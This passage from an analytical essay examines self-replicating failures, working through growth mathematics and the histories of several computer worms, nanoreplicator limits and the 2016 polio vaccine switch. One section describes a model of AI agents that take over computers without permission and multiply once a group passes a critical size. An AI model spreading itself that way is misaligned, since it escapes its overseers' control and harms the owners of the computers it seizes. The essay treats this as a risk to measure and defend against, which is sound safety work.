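Brown and Duguid use the economist Thomas Malthus as a warning against simply projecting growth forward. By his reckoning, the population would be 256 times larger by 2000 and food production only nine times larger. In fact, the population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. They add that exaggerating a threat can itself do harm, as Malthus's theory did when it helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of nineteenth-century Britain.

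Malthus's replicators were people, though, who could decide to have smaller families. A worm or a weed can't choose to reproduce less, so all restraint has to come from outside. Brown and Duguid accept that kudzu, a fast-growing vine, and a seaweed that escaped from aquariums have spread out of control where nothing eats them. The Morris worm only partly supports their point about networks, because it clogged the network that volunteers were using to send out fixes.

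Some of Brown and Duguid's reassurance is also out of date. They quoted the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, who said that artificial replicators work only in "carefully controlled artificial environments". That is still a good reason not to fear grey goo, but the environment a program needs is a computer, and there are billions of those. Brown and Duguid also thought intelligent replicators were a long way off because computers came nowhere near a five-year-old's language or common sense. In 2026, AI models hold long conversations and write most of the code at the companies that make them.

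### Lasting harm without copies

Some failures that don't reproduce are also irreversible. Brown and Duguid mention the insecticide DDT, which did long-term damage to species nobody meant to harm, and the farmland that people have turned into deserts and dust bowls. Drained aquifers and extinct species are other examples. The PARC worm, by contrast, spread by copying itself but was gone by the next morning. If special care is needed before release because some harm can't be undone, it should apply to anything whose harm is hard to undo, whether or not it makes copies.

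This is probably the best argument for a difference of degree. It means the other side can't claim that only reproducing failures are permanent, though they can still say that DDT, like nuclear waste, stops piling up when people stop making it, whereas copies may go on multiplying.

The two sides disagree about whether copies will keep multiplying and whether anyone can stop them, which are questions of fact. Those who see a difference of degree expect the copies to run out of room or meet resistance fairly soon, and they expect patches and recalls, which also spread quickly, to catch up. They think the last few copies will usually be a nuisance that dies out or that people can live with, and that most faulty replicators will stay as they are or get worse at spreading. Those who see a difference in kind doubt all of this and expect the copies to change in ways that defeat the remedies.

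## How far and how fast the copies multiply

People who see only a difference of degree are right that the copies eventually run out of room, but how reassuring that is depends on how much room there is and how quickly the copies fill it. The worm at Xerox PARC had only about a hundred machines to spread to. Later worms could spread across the whole internet, and one of them infected nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes.

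### Why some lines die out

When the reproduction number (R) is below one, each generation is on average R times the size of the one before, so each initial copy leads to an average total of 1/(1 − R) copies, including itself. At an R of 0.9, ten faulty copies lead to about 100 in all. Although such a failure reproduces, its maker can plan for it as a contained failure ten times the size.

Even when R is above one, many lines die out, because luck matters a great deal while there are only a few copies.

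The simplest way to see this is a birth-death model, in which all copies have the same chance of making another copy at any moment, and the same chance of disappearing. Suppose births happen twice as often as removals, so that R is two. One time in three, the first thing that happens to a single copy is its removal, and the line is over. Two times in three it is a birth, and then the line dies out only if the lines of both copies do. If q is the chance that one copy's line eventually dies out, then

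q = 1/3 + (2/3)q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 1/2, and the smaller is correct whenever births outnumber removals. So even with an R of two, a single copy has a 1/2 chance of leaving no lasting population. If ten copies start together, the chance that all ten lines die out is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

In this model, the chance that one copy's line dies out is 1/R. If R is 1.1, the line of a single copy dies out ten times in eleven, and even a group of ten copies produces a surviving line only about three times in five. An escape that died out is therefore weak evidence that the next one will too. The size of the first mistake can also matter a lot when there are only a few copies, which weakens the claim that it hardly matters for a reproducing failure.

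### Exponential and logistic growth

With many copies, luck averages out, and a population with plenty of room follows the equation

dN/dt = rN

The number of copies after t days is N = N₀e^(rt), where N₀ is the number at the start and r is the growth rate, meaning new copies per copy per day minus removals per copy per day. The doubling time is 0.693/r days. R is the number of new copies a copy makes before it disappears, so a copy that makes two has an R of two whether it lasts an hour or a year. R determines whether the population grows, but how fast it grows depends on r.

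The usual way to allow for limited room is to multiply the growth by the fraction of the room that is still free:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the largest number of copies the surroundings can sustain. The solution is

N = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀)e^(−rt))

This is logistic growth. While N is small, the bracket in the first equation is close to one and growth is almost exponential. As N approaches K, the bracket approaches zero and growth stops.

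Suppose a single copy starts to double every day, in surroundings with room for a million.

| Day | Copies with unlimited room | Copies with room for a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 31,700 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 512,000 |
| 25 | 33.6 million | 971,000 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 999,000 |

On day 10 the population is a thousandth of K, and nobody could tell from the counts that a limit exists. It reaches half of K just before day 20, when it is gaining more than 170,000 copies a day. If K were ten million instead of one million, the population would reach the halfway point only 3.3 days later, because a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings.

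Most of the time available to respond passes before there are many copies to notice. If people first notice the copies on day 13, when one percent of the room is full, they have less than a week before it is half full. Noticing them when there are a tenth as many would give people only another 3.3 days. Slowing the growth helps much more. If the copies took two days to double, the room would be half full on day 40 instead of day 20.

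### Code Red

Code Red was a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. The first version barely spread because its author made a mistake. Copies were supposed to try internet addresses at random, but they all worked through the same hundred lists, so a new copy mostly tried addresses that earlier copies had already tried. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) describes its spread as linear. Even if a program copies itself perfectly, the number of copies won't keep doubling unless the new copies find new machines to infect.

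Someone fixed the mistake, and the new version appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) reports that it infected 359,104 computers in roughly 13 hours. Moore and Shannon found that growth was exponential from 11:00 until 16:30 and that, at its peak, the worm infected more than 2,000 new machines a minute.

Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic equation to one organisation's hourly record of the worm's attempts to break in. They assumed that the number of vulnerable machines was fixed, that every copy searched at the same speed, and that nobody repaired anything during the outbreak. None of these assumptions was quite true, but the curve fitted reasonably well. In the early hours, each infected machine found about 1.8 others an hour, so the number of copies doubled every 23 minutes.

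*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a doubling time of 37 minutes instead. Part of the gap may come from dividing an hour by 1.8, which gives 33 minutes but ignores the machines that new copies infect in that time. The timing of the outbreak fits 23 minutes better. The fitted curve reaches its halfway point just before 17:00, about seven hours after the worm appeared. A single copy would have taken about seven hours to reach that point if it doubled every 23 minutes, and more than eleven if it doubled every 37.

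The worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC, but Staniford and colleagues think it had already found most of the machines it would ever find, because the number of copies had stopped rising a few hours earlier. Moore and Shannon think it would have infected more machines without the cutoff, though at a falling rate. They add that people repaired or disconnected many machines during the day. On either account, the worm had slowed by the evening mainly because it was running out of new machines to infect.

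Some computers had the wrong date, so the worm kept running on them and started to spread again on 1 August. This time each infected machine found only about 0.7 others an hour, and the number of infections doubled about every hour. The program hadn't changed, but Staniford and colleagues conclude that a little under 40 percent of the vulnerable machines were left because owners had fixed the rest. A copy that tries addresses at random takes longer to find a victim when there are fewer.

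For a worm like this, K and r are linked. In the million-copy example, changing K moved the halfway point by only a few days because r stayed the same. For Code Red, removing six in ten of the vulnerable machines also made the worm spread two and a half times more slowly, which gave people two and a half times as long to fix the rest.

### Slammer

The Slammer worm began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. CAIDA (2003), an internet measurement group, estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, give or take a second. Moore and colleagues report that the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but the true number was higher because errors in how the worm chose addresses hid some copies from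 their monitors.

Slammer spread nearly a hundred times faster than Code Red but probably infected far fewer machines. Code Red had to wait for answers from the addresses it tried, while Slammer could keep trying new ones as fast as its connection allowed. Its copies initially doubled every 8.5 seconds, a rate at which one copy would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. After about three minutes, the copies were together trying 55 million addresses a second, and growth slowed as they competed for capacity on parts of the network that could carry no more. Some networks failed altogether.

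The logistic equation accounts for a shortage of victims but not of network capacity, so it fitted Slammer's spread very well only until capacity ran out. The shortage slowed Slammer but didn't protect anyone for long, since the worm still infected almost every vulnerable machine. Unlike limits that reduce how many copies there can be, a limit of this kind only makes the population take longer to reach its maximum.

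The Slammer worm did most of its harm by congesting networks. It carried no instructions to damage anything, but the congestion caused airlines to cancel flights, cash machines to stop working, and an emergency call centre near Seattle to lose its data-entry terminals.

Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise. This response was quick by ordinary standards and relieved the congestion, but it did not limit the spread, because the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine long before the earliest blocks. Moore and colleagues conclude that only automatic defences could have acted in time. On a logistic curve, growing from one percent of K to half of K takes 6.6 doublings, which was about two and a half hours for Code Red. Someone who noticed Slammer at one percent would have had less than a minute before it reached half.

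Before Slammer, programs running on only about 20,000 computers seemed fairly safe from worms that search for targets at random, because a random search rarely finds one of those computers. Moore and colleagues calculate that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour. Having few targets still slows a worm, but no longer enough for people to step in.

### Replicators that outweigh the Earth

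Drexler's best-known calculation leaves out the carrying capacity. In *Engines of Creation*, he imagines a molecular machine of a billion atoms that places a million atoms per second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds. If only the original built copies, there would be 36 after ten hours, and a century's output would amount to a speck. If every copy also built copies, there would be over 68 billion after ten hours. Together they would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two days. Drexler adds that a bottle of chemicals supplying them would have run dry long before then.

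Robert Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to work out what would stop self-replicating nanomachines if they could feed on living things. Nobody has built one, so his paper, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), relies on estimates from physics and chemistry. If the machines were made largely of carbon, as he assumes, all the carbon in living things would make about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of them, or about one five-billionth of the Earth's mass.

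This ceiling is much lower than the one in Drexler's calculation, but every living thing would be dead by the time the machines reached it. Freitas thinks such a machine might copy itself in 100 seconds, ten times faster than Drexler assumed. A single machine's descendants could then use up all living carbon in 7,600 seconds, or about two hours, if nothing else held them back. With enough material to match the whole mass of the Earth, they would keep multiplying for only about another 40 minutes.

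Freitas therefore looks for anything that would slow the machines down. Drifting on the wind at ten metres a second, they would need nearly a month to spread around the world from one place. That would slow an accident, which would probably start in one place, but an attacker who released the machines at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut the time to six hours. The machines might also run short of chemical elements. Sulphur is the scarcest, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower, at least for the designs that existed in 2000.

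Waste heat is a tighter limit. Freitas estimates that building a kilogram of these machines would give off about 100 million joules. If the machines worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere, and the warming would still be obvious to climate scientists. Faster machines would be easier to spot because they would give off heat more quickly.

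Suppose the machines could copy themselves every 100 seconds and let the Earth's average surface temperature rise to 27°C. The exponential growth that makes Drexler's figures so alarming would end when the machines had converted only 0.001 percent of living matter, because heat would start to limit how fast they could copy themselves. After that, the total would grow by roughly the same amount each day, so each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before. The last 17 doublings would take about seven months.

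This reassurance depends on how much heat the machines waste. If they gave off a thousandth as much, the final doubling could take as little as 17 minutes without boiling the water around them. Freitas knew of no design that came close to this efficiency.

The hardest case for Freitas is a machine that floats in the air and builds copies from gases in the atmosphere, using sunlight for power. If the first machine and its copies each took about 46 minutes to copy themselves, they would block one percent of sunlight after 1.85 days. Freitas thinks that is roughly when existing instruments would detect them. Three and a half hours later, the machines would cover the sky. They would then shade one another, so their number would grow linearly, and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

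Freitas proposes to clear the air with small robots that can't copy themselves, launched from a million sites and carrying a very fine net. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours. With three and a half hours' warning, the copies would darken the sky well before the first sweep ended, although the robots could then catch up with a population that was no longer doubling. Instruments that could detect a population a million times smaller would increase the warning only to about 14 hours, which is still less than the time needed for one sweep.

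Freitas also gives a rule for holding replicators at a constant number. If a defending robot takes ten seconds to destroy a replicator that needs 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one kilogram of defenders can hold back 100 kilograms of replicators. But the number of defenders needed doubles whenever the replicators double, so a stock that was ample in the morning could be far too small by evening. Freitas therefore wants the defences in place beforehand. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which he wrote with Ralph Merkle, repeats his conclusion that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

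### When copies help one another

Worms and molecular machines mostly work separately, but AI agents can divide up a task and share what they find. A large group may therefore be able to do things that a small one can't. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this could change the growth of a population of agents that take over computers without permission.

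The count includes only agents that are running and able to help add more, which excludes copied files that nobody runs. Agents in the population can break into a computer and start a new agent there, or recruit one that somebody else was already running, so new members need not be exact copies.

If the agents work separately, the equation is

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

An attempt to add agents takes time τ and succeeds with probability q. Each success adds κ agents on average. During the same time, a fraction μ of the population drops out, perhaps because the agents use up their computing budget or someone shuts them down. The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ. This is equivalent to the usual threshold, R > 1, because an agent lasts for 1/μ attempts on average, which makes R equal to κq/μ. The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the population, so a group of ten thousand agents would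 decline under the same conditions as a group of ten.

When the agents collaborate, they make one joint attempt, and its chance of success, p(N), rises with the size of the group. Crawley and Tanaka picture the attempt as a search through branching sequences of steps, in which more agents can explore more branches. From this they derive

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate of a test group of N₀ agents, and β measures how much the agents gain by collaborating. Every doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by the same proportion. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the size at which gains and losses balance:

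N_crit = N₀((1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed in 10 percent of attempts. They would need to succeed in 20 percent to make up for their losses, so R is 0.5 and the group would die out. Collaboration helps only slightly, since with β at 0.035, doubling the group reduces the chance of failure by about 2.4 percent. Yet a group of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow, and at 10,000 agents R would be about 1.4.

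Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Whether an accidental release grows depends on its size, so 100 agents die out while 1,000 multiply. A laboratory could therefore run a proper safety test on a small group and learn nothing about whether a large one would grow.

The figure of 463 is only an illustration, and small changes in β change it a lot. Crawley and Tanaka estimated β from results that OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Their estimates range from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With those values, the critical size in the example could be anywhere from about 90 to about 1,800. Each estimate rests on three data points, and the test didn't involve adding agents to a population.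 OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, far more than in any of the published security tests.

The model also assumes that μ and κ don't change with population size. A constant loss rate μ seems unlikely, because a bigger population is easier to notice. The Morris worm attracted attention because there were too many copies. If the loss rate rises quickly enough with population size, a large population may do no better than a small one. A constant κ means agents never run short of computers to take over, so the model has no carrying capacity and a population above the critical size grows forever. Crawley and Tanaka say that their equation holds only until resources become scarce.

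In other versions of the model, large groups get in their own way. If communication becomes a bottleneck, so that extra agents eventually add almost nothing, the critical size in the example rises to about 550. In that case, if the gain from collaboration is also slightly smaller, no group of any size can grow. If very large groups actually do less useful work than smaller ones, the population grows only between about 760 and 2,610 agents, which makes 2,610 a sort of carrying capacity. The agents could avoid that limit by splitting into separate groups or leaving some members idle.

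The threshold still exists, but it could also be much higher than the formula suggests, because the formula relies on average growth. When agents work separately, some succeed while others fail, and in a large population the results average out. In a joint attempt, they all succeed or fail together. Suppose that a fifth of the agents drop out in every round and that a success adds one new agent for each existing one. At the critical size, one round in five succeeds, and the average change is zero. But in a typical run of five rounds, the population shrinks to 0.8 of its size four times and grows to 1.8 times its size once, which leaves it about a quarter smaller. For a typical population to hold steady, the success rate would have to be about 27.5 percent, which on the figures in the example takes nearly 8,000 agents rather than 463.

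### What is left when growth stops

Code Red and Slammer both soon ran out of machines to infect, as predicted, but only because they had already infected most of the vulnerable ones. Knowing that the limit K exists is of little use without knowing its size, which could be a hundred machines in one building or all the carbon in living things.

The K copies that remain when growth ends can go on doing harm for as long as they last, and if people remove only some of them, the rest may multiply to replace those. Sometimes most of the harm comes after the copies have spread. Moore and colleagues note that a worm could stop searching once it had infected every vulnerable machine, then lie dormant on 75,000 computers until its author wanted to use them. If it spread for only ten minutes, people might take days to work out what had happened and might never find many of the infected machines. Freitas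 worries about molecular machines that multiply quietly at first and start destroying things only when there are enough of them.

K can also change during an outbreak, so measuring it once at the start is not enough. Owners reduced it for Code Red by fixing their machines, and an AI worm that learned to run on new kinds of hardware could raise it.

The useful measurements for an ordinary worm are fairly easy to name. Researchers can count the machines with a particular flaw before any worm exploits it. Once a worm does, they can estimate its doubling time from the first hours of traffic, unless it spreads too fast for that, and compare the doubling time with how long people need to respond. The comparison matters more than either figure alone, since a doubling time of a day is slow for a team that can act in an hour but fast for one that needs a month.

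Nobody has yet observed AI agents taking off in the way Crawley and Tanaka describe, so estimates of the doubling time have to come from experiments. They want laboratories to increase the number of agents gradually in controlled surroundings and measure how often groups of each size succeed in adding members. Laboratories would also need to know how many new agents the captured computers could run and how quickly people shut down unauthorized agents. Crawley and Tanaka recommend repeating the experiments for every new generation of models, because more capable agents need a smaller group to take off. Laboratories should also measure the shutdown rate at several population sizes, since the threshold could disappear if large groups attract enough attention.

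## Whether recall and patching still work

Slow doubling helps only if people have a remedy that still works on the copies. Police and researchers have removed self-copying programs from thousands of computers by sending the programs commands, although Chargaff had thought recall was impossible for anything that reproduces. These removals depended more on whether the copies still accepted commands than on how many copies there were.

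### What a recall relies on

An ordinary recall requires someone with the responsibility and the right to repair or remove the units, a record of where the units are, and a way to reach them. It also requires that no new faulty units appear in the meantime, or the recall will never end. CrowdStrike met all four conditions when it withdrew its faulty file in 2024.

Copying removes the record of where the units are and usually puts them on other people's property, as happened with the Morris worm. It also keeps adding units as long as the reproduction number (R) is above one.

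The channel for sending instructions can survive copying, because a working copy includes whatever code the original had for receiving them. At Xerox PARC, nobody knew which machines held live segments of the worm, but the stop message worked on all of them. A channel can therefore make up for a missing record of where the copies are. If the copies report to a central address, as many malicious programs do, their reports can supply a new record. If the message travels much faster than the copies multiply, the new copies hardly matter.

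Viruses, weeds and insects have no code for receiving messages, so this method won't work on them unless an engineer builds in something similar.

### How many places need protection

People who can't reach the copies can still patch clean computers or vaccinate healthy children to keep the copies out. This doesn't require finding any copies or reaching every computer or child.

Suppose a copy would make R new copies if every place it tried were open. If a share p of the places is protected, and copies try places at random, it makes only R(1 − p). The population stops growing when that number is one or less, which means

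p ≥ 1 − 1/R

If R is two, protecting half the places is enough. If R is ten, it takes nine tenths.

Computer worms can have a much higher R than that. At Code Red's early rate of about 1.8 new machines an hour, a copy that ran for a day had an R of about 43, and owners would have had to protect 98 percent of the vulnerable machines to stop it. The 60 percent or so that they had fixed by 1 August only slowed the worm, because a copy could still infect about 17 new machines in a day.

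Removing copies sooner also lowers R, because a copy that lasts half as long makes half as many others. In August 2001, Code Red would have died out if people had removed each copy in less than about 85 minutes on average. The two remedies work together. If R is ten, protecting 80 percent of places lowers it to two, and then halving the time each copy lasts lowers it to one.

The formula assumes that protection is perfect. If a patch blocks only a fraction e of attempts, the share of machines that need it rises to (1 − 1/R)/e. With an R of ten and a patch that blocks 80 percent of attempts, that share is 112.5 percent, so patching every machine would not be enough. A worm that tailored its attack to each machine would cause this problem for any single patch, because the patch would close only one of its ways in.

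It also assumes that the protected places are evenly mixed with the rest. A country may have protected nine tenths of its people overall but only half in one district. With an R of ten, each copy in that district makes five more.

### Conficker

Conficker, a worm that began to spread in November 2008, used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked the patch in January 2009. Protecting two thirds of machines stops a worm only if its R is three or less, and Conficker's was evidently higher. Conficker's creators had also made the patch less useful in late December by releasing a version that could also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords.

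The worm also turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs on the machines it infected, and blocked access to security websites. Microsoft could still protect clean machines automatically, but not infected ones.

Conficker did have its own channel for receiving instructions. Each copy checked 250 web addresses a day from a list that kept changing, and Conficker's creators had to register only one of them. In January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, researchers and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a working group to register or block the whole list each day. The group mostly succeeded, but two small mistakes in March let the creators update some of the copies. The new version chose from 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates from copy to copy. In April the creators used it to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people.

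The working group could log the copies that contacted its addresses, but it couldn't make them delete themselves, because Conficker accepted only instructions with its authors' digital signature. So the group had a rough record of the infected machines but could act on it only through their owners.

Owners were slow to remove the worm from their machines. In a typical country the number of infected machines peaked in late 2010, when the worm had run out of vulnerable ones, and then fell by about 37 percent a year, halving every 18 months. Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years, although its creators had abandoned it long ago. In many countries it disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, which means that owners of infected machines were less likely than other people to upgrade.

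Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers clean them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries got rid of the Conficker worm faster than others. The comparison covered only a handful of centres, so it could have missed a modest effect. Some providers may have ignored the worm because nobody was controlling it any more. Two North American providers that did warn their customers said that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

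Software piracy seems to have mattered much more. The peak was about 5.5 times higher in countries with a lot of pirated software than in countries with little, after allowing for their general level of computer development. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that automatic updates work better than notices people have to act on.

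### WannaCry and Emotet

WannaCry, the worm that encrypted files around the world in May 2017, also exploited a flaw that had already been patched. Microsoft had released the patch two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Before doing anything else, each copy of the worm tried to contact a particular web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. Nobody owned the address until Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found it in the code and registered it, without knowing what that would do. Registering it halted the attack after seven hours, according to Halstead and Righetti.

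Like the stop message at PARC, the off switch worked on copies that nobody had located. It didn't recover files that the worm had already encrypted or protect machines that couldn't reach the address. Somebody also had to keep the address online while attackers tried to knock it off the internet. It was luck that the switch existed, and anyone writing another worm could leave it out.

Emotet was a criminal program that spread mainly through email attachments, so a person usually had to open a file before it could copy itself. Its operators controlled the infected computers from their own servers and regularly sent them updates. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers and sent their own update through the same channel. The update cut the copies off from the criminals and made Emotet uninstall itself on 25 April.

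Police did this without having to persuade any owner of an infected computer to act. It was probably as close to an ordinary recall as is possible when nobody has a list of the copies. But the operation didn't stop the people who knew how to make more, and in November 2021 Emotet returned, installed on computers that another criminal program had already infected.

### PlugX

Hackers linked to China have used PlugX, a program for controlling other people's computers, since at least 2008, according to The Hacker News (2024). In about 2020, one group made a version that copies itself onto any flash drive plugged into an infected computer. When someone opens the drive on another computer, it can infect that one too. The copies all connected to a single internet address, which the operators eventually abandoned, but the program kept spreading.

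In September 2023, the French security company Sekoia took over the address for $7. Its researchers Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses contacted it each day, and more than 2.5 million did so over six months. The daily figure is the better guide to the number of infected computers because one machine can appear in the records many times under different addresses. Asghari and colleagues point out, in discussing Conficker, that some providers give each customer a new address every day.

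PlugX didn't require commands to be digitally signed, so outsiders could send it commands, including a built-in one that made it delete itself. Sekoia could have removed it from any computer that contacted them by sending the same short reply each time, but the flash drives would still have been infected. Aimé and Meslay therefore wrote a small program that also cleaned the flash drive if it was plugged in at the time. That meant rearranging folders and deleting files on a stranger's drive, which they considered very intrusive.

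Neither method could deal with copies on networks without internet access or on unused drives. Aimé and Meslay therefore call the worm "nearly unstoppable", even though they could send commands to every copy that contacted them.

The law was also an obstacle. Deleting a program from someone else's computer without permission can be a crime, even if the program is malicious, so Sekoia left the decision to national authorities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of their infected networks and 22 were interested in having those networks cleaned, but only ten went ahead. Sekoia sent its clean-up to 5,539 internet addresses in those ten countries. The Hacker News quotes a Sekoia report, updated in December 2024, which explains that the number was small because the most infected countries hadn't asked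 for help and some of the others had chosen only particular networks.

The United States ran its own operation with the same commands. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the FBI first tested the commands to make sure they did nothing to a computer except delete PlugX. It then obtained nine warrants, the last of which expired in January 2025, and removed the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks. According to an account quoted in Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers*, at least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. The number cleaned is less than a tenth of that, but the share of infected computers cleaned was probably higher, since one computer can use several addresses.

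A channel this open is also dangerous, because anyone else who took over the address could have used the same copies for a new attack. Aimé and Meslay give this as a reason to remove the copies even though their owners had lost interest.

### Recalling a live vaccine

In April 2016, health officials around the world recalled an oral polio vaccine, a product that reproduces. The vaccine contains live polioviruses, weakened so that they rarely cause disease. They multiply in a vaccinated child's gut and produce immunity there, which makes the child less likely to catch polio later and pass it on. They can also spread to other people.

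The oral polio vaccine can fail in two ways. *Type 2 poliovirus detection after global withdrawal of trivalent oral vaccine* estimates that the vaccine causes paralysis in one or two of every million people vaccinated, which is a contained failure. About once in every 500 million vaccinations, virus from the vaccine regains its strength and starts an outbreak, which is a reproducing failure. These outbreaks usually begin where few children are immune.

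The vaccine contained all three types of poliovirus. Wild type 2 had not caused a case since 1999, but the type 2 virus in the vaccine was still paralysing children. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015) attributes to it more than 97 percent of the 686 cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks since 2006. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes the World Health Organization (WHO), therefore decided to remove type 2 from the vaccine everywhere at once.

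The official evaluation, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), describes the plan. Over two weeks, 155 countries and territories replaced the old vaccine with one containing only types 1 and 3, and were supposed to destroy any left over. Countries were also meant to give every child at least one injection of killed vaccine, which can't start an outbreak. GPEI kept 519 million doses of live type 2 vaccine for any outbreaks that followed. It expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer each year after that.

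The recall of the vials went fairly well, although most countries checked fewer than 30 percent of their local health facilities and found plenty of old vaccine in the ones they checked. Molodecky and Sutter think leftover vials may have started one outbreak, in Pakistan in 2019. Nearly all the other outbreaks began where health workers had recently used type 2 vaccine on purpose.

Withdrawing the vials did not remove the virus that was already spreading. At least three outbreaks, in Somalia, Syria and the Philippines, were under way undetected at the time of the switch. Others started from the last vaccination campaigns before it. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, health workers gave the old vaccine nationwide in March and April 2016, after almost a year without a type 2 campaign, and the resulting outbreaks were detected about a year later. Only about one type 2 infection in 2,000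 causes paralysis, so the virus can infect many children before anyone notices it.

For the first two years there were outbreaks in only four countries. After that the numbers rose sharply.

| Year after the switch | Children paralysed by vaccine-derived type 2 | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 84 | 7 |
| Fourth | 544 | 21 |
| Fifth | over 1,000 | 24 |
| Sixth | 758 | 20 |
| Seventh | 601 | 20 |

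In the eight years after the switch, vaccine-derived type 2 virus paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, and GPEI spent over $1.8 billion responding to outbreaks. In the six years or so before the switch, there were 318 cases in 15 countries. GPEI's early article *Study shows “the switch” was a success* judged the project by how smoothly countries changed vaccines. Molodecky and Sutter call it a failure because of what happened to the virus.

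The withdrawal did reduce the contained kind of failure. Molodecky and Sutter estimate that the old vaccine paralysed 200 to 400 people a year directly, and GPEI's *OPV Cessation* attributes up to 38 percent of such cases to type 2. Ending its routine use may therefore have prevented as many as 150 cases a year, or about 1,200 over eight years. But outbreaks paralysed roughly 2,900 more children in that time than the 400 or so expected at the old rate.

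Part of the reason is that the protected share was falling. Children born after the switch no longer routinely got live type 2 vaccine, and the injected vaccine prevents paralysis but does much less to stop a child from passing on the virus. In Egypt, the virus circulated for about two years, from 2020 to 2022, without paralysing anyone, because more than 95 percent of children were getting their routine vaccines. Protection against harm counts towards 1 − 1/R only to the extent that it also prevents copying.

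Even so, Molodecky and Sutter don't think the failure was inevitable. They mostly blame slow and narrow responses to outbreaks. Pakistan and Syria quickly stopped their early outbreaks with large campaigns, while Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not. In the fourth year, 42 percent of virus detections were outside the area that the latest campaigns had covered, and for 44 percent, the next campaign came more than three months after officials learned of the virus. Alleman, Jorba and colleagues note in *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks* (2020) that the forecasts had assumed rapid and effective control.

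The programme had also made it hard to change course. Manufacturers had stopped making type 2 vaccine because the plan was to eradicate the virus. When the stockpile ran low, health officials shrank their campaigns to make it last. Cases rose more than sixfold between the third year and the fourth, but doses used stayed at about 110 million.

GPEI accepts that there were shortcomings and says immunity in some places was lower than it had estimated. It also says that cases fell by about 60 percent from 2020 to 2023 and were still falling in 2024. Later figures from WHO (2026) show that cases rose from 396 in 2023 to 448 in 2024, then fell to 228 in 2025, with 80 in 2026 by 11 August. The current target for stopping the outbreaks is 2028, twelve years after the recall (WHO, *Statement of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

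### Remedies that copy themselves

Health workers fight these outbreaks with live type 2 vaccine, the product that GPEI recalled. They use it because it produces immunity in the gut, where it can stop the virus from spreading, and because it may reach some children whom the vaccinators miss. But it can also start new outbreaks. Molodecky and Sutter count 26 separate vaccine-derived type 2 strains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo since the switch, 22 of which came from vaccine given inside the country. Health workers have stopped about 70 percent of the 26, but new ones have kept appearing.

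The formula explains why the same vaccine can end one outbreak and start another. A campaign that raises the protected share above 1 − 1/R stops both the outbreak and the spread of the vaccine virus. One that falls short leaves enough susceptible children for both to keep spreading, so a weak campaign can be worse than one would expect from its coverage figures.

Since 2021 most countries have used a new type 2 polio vaccine whose weakened virus is less likely to regain the ability to cause paralysis. GPEI says health workers have given over 1.2 billion doses of it. By May 2024 it had started at least 15 new strains in ten countries and caused 94 cases of paralysis. Many countries put off using the older vaccine they had while they waited for the new one, and Molodecky and Sutter think the delay let outbreaks grow.

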